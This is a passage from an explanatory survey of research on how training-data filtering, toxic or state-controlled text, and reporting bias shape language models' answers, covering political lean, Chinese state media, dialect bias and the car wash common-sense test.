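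Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Gururangan and colleagues also scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated as reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. A filter trained to recognise the style of professional writing will pass false news written in that style.

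Gururangan and colleagues knew little about the writers beyond where they went to school. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) learned more by collecting 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe their work, interests and location. They ran ten filters on another page from each site. With a GPT-3-style filter, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors, and keeping only the top 10% kept 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average.

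Lucy and colleagues did not find every bias they expected. Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, partly because many of the organisations' pages were short product pages. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. But pages from Asia fared worse with programs that identify English, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained product or place names that the program mistook for another language.

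Newer audits have found the same problem in later filters. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The dialect's share of documents fell about thirtyfold, from roughly 0.03% in FineWeb to about 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Keeping everything would not represent the dialect fairly either. Checkers thought about half of the C4 texts in which they found its features were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were advertising copy that imitated the dialect, and many did not seem to be written by a person.

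Filters against harmful text have a similar side effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filtering methods they found. The methods reduced harmful text but also made vulnerable groups less visible in the corpus. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, then compared four filters on Common Crawl sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A list of sexual words used to filter C4 flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people slightly less often than those that mentioned cisgender people.

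In the same audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This is not a general error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two readers cannot represent the public. The students' reasons show why context matters. For example, they wanted to keep a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which one filter had flagged as toxic.

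### Training on bad text on purpose

Whether filtering is worth the loss of so much harmless text depends on how much damage bad text would do. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four post-trained models further on Twitter posts. In the main comparison, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens, and all the models then received the same short round of instruction training.

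The results for one of them, Meta's Llama 3 8B, were as follows. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | Before training | Control posts only | Half junk | Junk only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Finding and combining facts in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Complying with harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

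The model trained on junk often skipped steps in its reasoning. More instruction training and more training on clean text helped but did not fully restore the lost ability.

Training on the control posts also lowered the scores, so some of the damage came from the extra training or from tweets in general. Junk posts were also much shorter than control posts, which could explain part of the decline on long texts, although Xing and colleagues report that popularity indicated the overall effect better than length did. Small amounts of junk did little harm to reasoning. With 20% junk, the science score was 71.2, less than a point below the control. When Xing and colleagues instead defined junk by content, using a model to pick out clickbait and superficial posts, the science score held up at 80% junk and fell only when all the text was junk, a mix that no developer uses to train a model.

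Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in training data can help a model. They trained models with about a billion weights from scratch on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, up to 25% of the total. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose, but they also became better at recognising toxic text. A moderate amount of 4chan also slightly improved their general knowledge scores.

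When Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxic output, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, though the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text became too high. Their method finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. This works badly if the direction overlaps with those for unrelated ideas, because suppressing one then disturbs the others. In a toy model, they measured the overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between one feature's direction and any other's (0 for no overlap, 1 for complete overlap). It fell sharply as they added more examples of a rare feature. Similarly, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of language models that had been trained on 4chan text.

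The two experiments are compatible. Xing and colleagues trained finished models on junk, then gave them general instruction training that did not target the damage. Li and colleagues mixed toxic text with much more clean text from the start, then corrected for toxicity specifically. Before that correction, their models also behaved worse, as the "brain rot" result would suggest. The experiments also measured different outcomes. A model can learn to recognise abuse from examples of it, but it is hard to see how short viral posts would teach it to reason through a science question. Both experiments used small models, so the right share of toxic text for a large one is unknown. Li and colleagues say that 25% is too much.

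### Pages that crawlers cannot collect

A filter can only choose among the pages a crawler has fetched, and publishers increasingly refuse to let AI companies fetch theirs. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some sites also block their requests.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites shut out at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Across six snapshots from September 2023 to May 2025, reputable sites rapidly added restrictions, while the rate for misinformation sites stayed below 10%. Both kinds of site used technical blocks.

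A crawler that obeyed these files could therefore collect a less reliable sample of the news each year. If every site that blocks any AI crawler blocked this one, it could read about 40 of every 100 reputable sites and 91 of every 100 misinformation sites. In a sample drawn equally from both groups, misinformation sites would rise from 50% to 69%. This is an extreme case, because many sites block only some AI crawlers, and it counts sites rather than pages. Old copies of blocked pages also remain in archives, and large companies can buy licences, as Google and OpenAI did with Reddit. But a developer who relies on free, recent pages cannot expect a quality filter to correct the imbalance if the filter scores reliable and unreliable news about equally, as the one Gururangan and colleagues tested did.

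## Does skew in training text cause skew in answers?

Training text over-represents some groups and opinions, and models' answers often over-represent the same ones. This similarity alone doesn't prove that the text causes the skew in answers, because post-training also changes a model's answers, and the wording of a test can make one answer more likely than another.

A convincing case that skewed text causes skewed answers would combine three findings. Across subjects or models, more skewed training text should go with more skewed answers. Copies of one model should answer differently after otherwise identical training on texts that differ only in their skew. Finally, the chatbots people use should show the pattern the experiment predicts, but only on subjects where the text is skewed.

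Only training experiments can show whether skewed text causes skewed answers. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes one on gender bias. Models identify whom a pronoun refers to more accurately when its gender matches the stereotype of the person's profession. The researchers swap the pronouns in pretraining documents that mention those professions, retrain the model and test it again. Nobody outside the companies that build large commercial models can do this with them, so researchers experiment on small models and look for the same pattern in the large ones.

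### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues compared the politics of training text with that of the resulting models. They used three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, because their pretraining corpora don't overlap. They drew random samples of English documents, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the corpus and the model's answers.

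| Corpus | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
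| Ranked answers | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere, and by most in the post-training data, which contained less political text overall.

The ratios depend on the two models that did the labelling. On American news articles that people had labelled, the models recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. This error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, since the models labelled only about 5% of the pretraining documents as political. But neutral documents are so common that an error rate of even 1% would produce about a fifth of those labels. The check on web documents didn't measure this error rate, because it included only documents with a political lean.

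Ceron and colleagues also matched documents to the 94 most visited American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched documents, depending on the corpus. This is further evidence that the training text skews left, but the skew may reflect American online news more than how developers choose text, since 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left.

To compare text with answers, the researchers scored both on eight policy issues. The score for a corpus is

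(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59. On restricting migration, 234 were in favour and 280 against, which gives −0.09.

The models' scores come from 239 statements taken from websites that help European voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. The researchers put each statement in six versions, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, and combined each version with 12 sets of instructions. They sampled 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement. A model's stance on a policy is the average

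(1/n) × Σ aⱼrⱼ,

where n is the number of statements about the policy, rⱼ is the model's response to statement j, from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), and aⱼ is positive if agreeing means supporting the policy and negative if it means opposing it. A model that always supports a policy scores 1, and one that wavers scores close to 0.

The average correlation was 0.88 across the seven pairings of a model with a corpus it was trained on. (The table has six rows because two versions of Olmo 3 had the same result and share the last one.) Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon2 and includes zero for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

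A high correlation is also easy to get with these issues. The left-leaning position is to support the policy on four of them and to oppose it on the other four. Based on the published counts, a hypothetical model that gave the left-leaning answer equally strongly on all eight would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon2's. The figure of 0.88 therefore mostly reflects that the text and the models both lean left, and is weak evidence that models copy the finer pattern of opinion in their text.

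Ceron and colleagues' result also cannot link a model to its own corpus. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would resemble a corpus it had never seen almost as closely as the one it was trained on. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association, not proof of cause. Their most useful evidence about timing comes from Olmo 3, whose base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions. Post-training therefore did not create the lean in that model, although it may have strengthened it.

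### Text that a government controls

State-controlled media make a better test case, because researchers can trace the text to its source. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for state-coordinated text. They compared its documents with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two assistants checked pairs that had only just qualified, and one judged that 86% involved copying, the other 95%.

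About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of this text in the corpus.

Waight and colleagues found that matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from the Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia articles on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

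OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised any state-coordinated media. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media, gave the models the first half of each and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Predictable wording doesn't explain this, because in CulturaX the openings of the state phrases had more varied continuations than the openings of the ordinary ones. The phrases were therefore probably in the models' training text, though the test didn't measure whether they had changed the opinions in the models' answers.

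### Adding state media to a model's training

In the third study, the training experiment, Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose training data included very little Chinese. They trained copies of it further, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. The third was ordinary web text of similar length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed. They then gave every copy the same short course of instruction training, almost all of it in English.

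The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China, so a score of 50% would mean no change. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web text also moved the answers in China's favour, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both said it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

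All the copies had the same instruction training, so that training can't explain why they differed. A general effect of training on Chinese text can't explain it either, since ordinary Chinese text had a weaker effect. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is less well controlled, because the topic categories were broad and the two sets of articles may have covered different events. The effect was much smaller for questions about other countries, and smaller in English than in Chinese. It spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. A repeat with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, led to the same conclusions.

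The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The design probably exaggerates the effect that the same articles would have in a commercial model, because the scripted articles came last before a brief round of instruction training, and text seen later in training tends to have more influence. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, so a company that does a lot of post-training in Chinese may weaken the influence of such text, intentionally or not.

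### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in each language. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language and the assistants couldn't tell which answer was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For other questions the average was 52.8%, close to chance, though the Chinese answer clearly won on some of them and clearly lost on others.

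With language models as judges and a larger set of questions, the share for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The judges' mistakes seem to matter little, because correcting the results with a sample of human judgments barely changed them.

The fifth study used questions from real people, because researchers' questions can differ from what users ask. It included 822 requests that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between the languages remained. Waight and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat begin with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of these requests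 ask the model to write something, often a school essay or a work document, so the slant may reach people who never used the chatbot.

The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so the country's own media probably supply much of the political text in that language. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

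Waight and colleagues say that none of these studies is decisive alone and that each has possible explanations besides state influence, but they argue that influence through training text fits all six best. They acknowledge that they can identify only some of the text a state has shaped, and that nobody has a commercial model trained without it for comparison. Their argument doesn't depend on governments having intended to influence models. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to do so in the past, though they expect it in future.

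### Newer models

The Nature paper tested models that their makers have since replaced, so the team repeated the audits on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports that nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, all gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Good Authority reports that the link with press freedom also holds for GPT-5.5.

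These reruns handle refusals differently from the original studies, which limits the comparison. The original audits counted a refusal as an answer, and it usually lost to the answer it was compared with. The reruns drop any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions about China and five other countries. In *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models mostly refuse the most sensitive questions, the results for models that refuse often mainly cover milder questions.

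*Memorization Evidence* also found that newer models completed more of the memorised phrases. Part of this increase could come from the method. The team told only the newer models to continue the text without comment, and allowed them longer answers. It then searched the whole answer for the missing words, so longer answers had more chances to match. The finding that models complete state phrases more often than ordinary phrases is less affected, because both sets of phrases went through the same procedure.

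Comparing a model's answers between languages can miss a skew that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave its more favourable answer in Chinese in only 59% of comparisons about China, because its English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language. It ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. English-language web text can hardly explain this, since other companies' models learn from it too. DeepSeek's own choices of training text or its post-training are more likely causes.

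### Post-training, national sentiment and wording

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) most directly challenges Waight and colleagues, arguing that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. It measured how favourable seven base models and their post-trained versions were to China, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is neutral. Six of the base models were close to neutral, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had learned mainly from Chinese-language text and scored −0.15. After Alibaba's post-training, Qwen scored 2.91, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

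Base models often answer direct questions badly, so they can look neutral when they are only inconsistent. That doesn't explain Qwen's score, since its base model followed the test's format almost every time. The seventh base model, GLM 4, had strong preferences that post-training reduced. The paper sets it aside because its developer may already have trained it on instructions, which is plausible but can't be checked.

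Qwen's result shows that learning from a lot of Chinese text doesn't automatically produce a base model that favours China, and that a developer can produce a large bias afterwards. This is compatible with the Llama 2 experiment, in which only the text differed between the copies, if text creates associations that have little effect on a base model's direct choices but influence its answers once it has learned to act as an assistant. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require varying both the pretraining text and the post-training in the same experiment.

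For American models, post-training is a less natural explanation of the gap between languages. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious motive to make their models more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with little press freedom. They could have done so by accident, for example if most of their post-training was in English and made the models more critical in that language. But then answers in Danish or Estonian should also be more favourable than answers in English, and answers in the languages of the freest countries generally weren't. Raters' opinions could also matter if companies hire different raters for different languages.

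Another possible explanation is that people in some countries write more warmly about their governments without any direction from the state. The Llama experiment suggests this is not the full explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than either other news or ordinary Chinese text. Ordinary Chinese text still had some effect, but censorship also limits the opinions people express in it.

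In the 37-country study, Waight and colleagues checked whether some languages make models more positive about everything by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. They generally didn't find the same link with press freedom, although models were somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of less free countries. The study can't separate the effect of press freedom from that of other factors that go with it. For example, Turkmenistan and Tajikistan have little press freedom, but little text exists in Turkmen or Tajik either. Small languages don't fully explain the result, since India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Vietnam are also in the lowest press freedom category and their languages have many millions of speakers.

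Wording is the easiest of the three explanations to test. Ceron and colleagues varied each statement 72 ways, and Waight and colleagues found the same gap with their own questions and with users' requests. A subtler problem is that the judges were always asked which of two answers was more favourable, so an answer can win consistently by being only slightly warmer. A share of 88% can therefore come from many small differences or from large ones. In the Llama experiment, GPT-4o also rated each answer separately, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

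### Gender and dialect

Studies of gender suggest that models don't simply copy their training text term by term. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models that have to choose a masculine or feminine form for terms that describe people. None of the models closely followed the gender each term most often had in the training text, but the text's overall skew toward masculine forms still influenced them. Changing the pronouns around one profession might therefore do less than the invented corpus of nurses would suggest, because a model can also learn a general preference for masculine forms.

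The evidence on dialect is unusually consistent. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested how 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China rate texts, a task researchers now often give to models to save time. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional than texts in standard American English, and their writers as less educated and less employable. The difference in employability was statistically significant for 14 models. Sixteen models also rated the writers as less intelligent, 11 of them significantly so. The results were much less uniform when the texts signalled race through a name instead of dialect.

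The paper attributes these ratings to prejudice in the training text. It argues that one organisation's methods can't explain a pattern found in models from so many. That rules out a mistake by a single company, but it doesn't show whether the pattern comes from pretraining or post-training, since most developers use similar web text for the first and similar methods of rating answers for the second. The study didn't include training a model on altered text, so the cause remains unproven by the standard of the Llama experiment.

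There is evidence that both pretraining and post-training contribute. Filters leave very little African American English in pretraining text, so models train on few examples of how its speakers write about ordinary subjects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research which found that reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English. The paper also reports Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models described African Americans favorably when a prompt mentioned race but harshly when only the dialect indicated it. The contrast was greatest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Post-training seems to have corrected only the prejudice that raters could easily see.

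The size of the bias depends partly on how it is tested. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models show more bias when they are given texts in two dialects together than when they judge each separately. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who asks it to score each application alone. The paper does not establish how much such ratings change real decisions. Measuring that would require following the ratings through an actual hiring process.

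## Why is common sense hard to learn from text?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that nearly all adults share, such as that people breathe, that a dropped glass may break, and that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. People seldom write these things down because their readers already know them. A corpus would therefore give a distorted picture of ordinary life even if every group of people wrote its fair share of the text.

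### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Suppose one kind of event happens a million times and people mention it 10 times, while another kind happens 10 times and people mention it 1,000 times. The first kind is 100,000 times as common as the second in the world, but only one hundredth as common in the text. A program that treated mentions as a measure of frequency would misjudge the ratio between the two by a factor of 10 million.

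The error comes from the number of mentions per event, which is 0.00001 for the first kind and 100 for the second:

ratio in text = ratio in the world × (0.00001 / 100) = 100,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.01.

Anybody who knew both mention rates could correct the error, but counting words in a corpus gives only the ratio in text.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for this effect in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". They also compared the text with American accident records for 2006, which list 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, a ratio of about 1,200 to 1. Yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The comparison is rough because the text came from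 many countries and years, but that can hardly explain a distortion of more than 2,000 times.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for reporting bias. People try to tell others only as much as they need to know, so they don't mention that an acquaintance has two legs. The philosopher Paul Grice called this habit the maxim of quantity. People also write more about interesting events, such as murder, than about routine ones, such as breathing. The same habits affect descriptions of objects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Some knowledge hardly appears in text because people learn it before they can talk, for example that solid objects keep their shape and that nothing can be in two places at once.

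Text does contain indirect evidence of what people take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. A model trained to predict the next word can learn such expectations from sentences that never state them. It still has to overcome the misleading frequencies in text, which *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests is one reason models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones.

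### Writing common sense down

Researchers have tried to collect the facts that people leave out. In the Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, specialists entered facts and rules by hand. Lenat recalled that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database included only famous people from that period. A collection made by experts can therefore have reporting bias too. Gordon and Van Durme note that databases like Cyc cover simple facts, such as which organs people have, but that much everyday knowledge is too subtle and varied to list.

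Open Mind Common Sense, a project described in 2002, collected everyday facts from volunteers on the web. These became the starting point for ConceptNet, a database that also draws on expert sources and stores each fact as two terms joined by a relation, such as "is a" or "used for". For ATOMIC, published in 2019, researchers paid online workers to write if-then statements about everyday events, including what a person is likely to want or feel afterwards. Developers then trained models on these collections, including COMeT, which learned from ConceptNet and could generate new statements in the same form.

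The contributors also entered their prejudices. ConceptNet links "lawyer" to "dishonest" and lists brainwashing as a use of churches. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how common such statements are. They looked up 329 words for nationalities, religions, genders and professions in ConceptNet and in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from web pages. One program then labelled each statement's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and another labelled its regard the same way, meaning how favourably the statement presents the group.

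In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were positive or negative when measured by sentiment, and 3.4% when measured by regard. In GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%. The percentages include flattering generalisations as well as hostile ones, since Mehrabi and colleagues count "British people are brilliant" as an unfair generalisation. Many ConceptNet entries are just definitions, such as that an American is a citizen of America, which probably explains part of the difference.

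The labels are also unreliable for individual statements. Mehrabi and colleagues had online workers check a sample from ConceptNet. The regard program had labelled about twice as many of these statements prejudiced as the workers did, and the sentiment program about half as many. ConceptNet does contain prejudiced statements, but their share is therefore uncertain. COMeT reproduced this prejudice, for example by generating the statement that Mexicans cause poverty. Training it only on statements that both programs had labelled neutral raised the share of its output that human raters considered neutral from 55.8% to 60.5%, but the share they judged valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%.

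### Everyday knowledge in different countries

Much of what people consider common sense depends on where they live, such as what time families have dinner or what children eat as a snack at school. People in any country have little reason to write these things down. Moroccans also write a much smaller share of the web than Americans do, so a language model will probably learn less about everyday life in Morocco than in the United States.

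*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge for 33 combinations of language and culture. In each place, at least five native speakers answered questions about food, sport, work, family, education and holidays without using a search engine or a language model. The table gives the percentage of short answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that matched a native speaker's answer.

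| Questions about | Local language tested | Score in that language | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Singapore | Tamil | 65.2 | 85.2 |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

The gap between France and Morocco was 47 points when GPT-4.1 answered in French and Arabic, and 24 points when it answered in English, so about half of the gap disappeared in English. The other half seems to come from GPT-4.1 having learned less about Morocco. The Tamil scores point to a similar conclusion, because GPT-4.1 did much better on Singapore than on Sri Lanka.

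These scores understate what the model knows. Ousidhoum and colleagues adjusted for differences in spelling and grammar but otherwise required an exact match, so a reasonable answer in different words counted as wrong. This probably lowers the score most for Moroccan Arabic, which people spell in many ways. Five people are also too few to represent a country's habits. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

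### Should you walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models for Opper, a company that sells access to many of them through one service. On a single run, 42 wrongly recommended walking. Wunderlich then asked each model 10 more times. Five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered correctly every time, and 33 never did. Another company, Rapidata, gave 10,000 people the same two choices, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven models answered correctly more often than that over their 10 runs.

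Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since the article recommends adding context to a model's prompt, which Opper's product helps customers do. The human figure is lower than one might expect for such an easy question, possibly because some people tapped one of the two buttons without much thought. Even so, nearly three in ten respondents made the same mistake as the models.

A right answer doesn't always show common sense. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on its first run, reasoning that walking would pollute more once the production of the walker's food was included. In 10 further runs, it gave the same kind of argument but recommended walking every time.

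Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated what the models were responding to. They used seven open-weight models, for which researchers can read the exact probability of each answer, and calculated the log-odds

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive).

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and a positive score means walking is more probable. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave walking the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to one). The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored −2.4, or about 11 to 1 in favour of driving.

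Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The car must be at the car wash, so driving is the right choice however near it is, and the score should stay below zero at every distance. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if it is near and drive if it is far. In all seven models, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Changing the destination to a car wash only lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. In the six models that got the question wrong, this was too little to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, and they switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

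GPT-OSS-120B followed the same pattern but started from a weaker preference for walking, scoring only 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Changing the destination to a car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, which gives about −1.6 at that distance and therefore the right answer, driving.

Li and colleagues also hid or altered parts of the question. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal of getting the car washed had smaller effects that didn't always go in the same direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement words, so the experiment supports only the general finding that the stated distance influenced the answers more than the goal did.

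### Testing whether a model noticed the requirement

A model that recommends driving to every destination would get the car wash question right without taking the car into account. To identify such models, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. For example, someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. Their test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs, and human raters confirmed the right answers to both questions in each pair. The table shows how often a few of the models chose the more cautious option, such as driving, when an unstated requirement made it necessary and when it was unnecessary. Li and colleagues calculated the difference between these rates from unrounded figures.

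| | Cautious when necessary | Cautious when unnecessary | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% in the first column and have a difference of 0. Of the 10 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the first column but only the fourth-largest difference. Nine of the 10 had a smaller difference than the human raters. The human figure is somewhat inflated, though, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which the raters had largely agreed.

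The models still had particular trouble when an object had to be in a particular place. They chose the necessary option in 73% of these cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement, such as getting an official document certified, which a cheap copy shop can't do. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving an average of only 46% of the time. Li and colleagues ran these tests in July 2026, when the original car wash question was already well known, so some models may have learned its answer without learning to handle similar questions.

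### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model that answers the car wash question wrongly may never have learned that the car has to be there, or it may have learned this but not used it. More text about car washes would help only in the first case, so developers need to know which it is.

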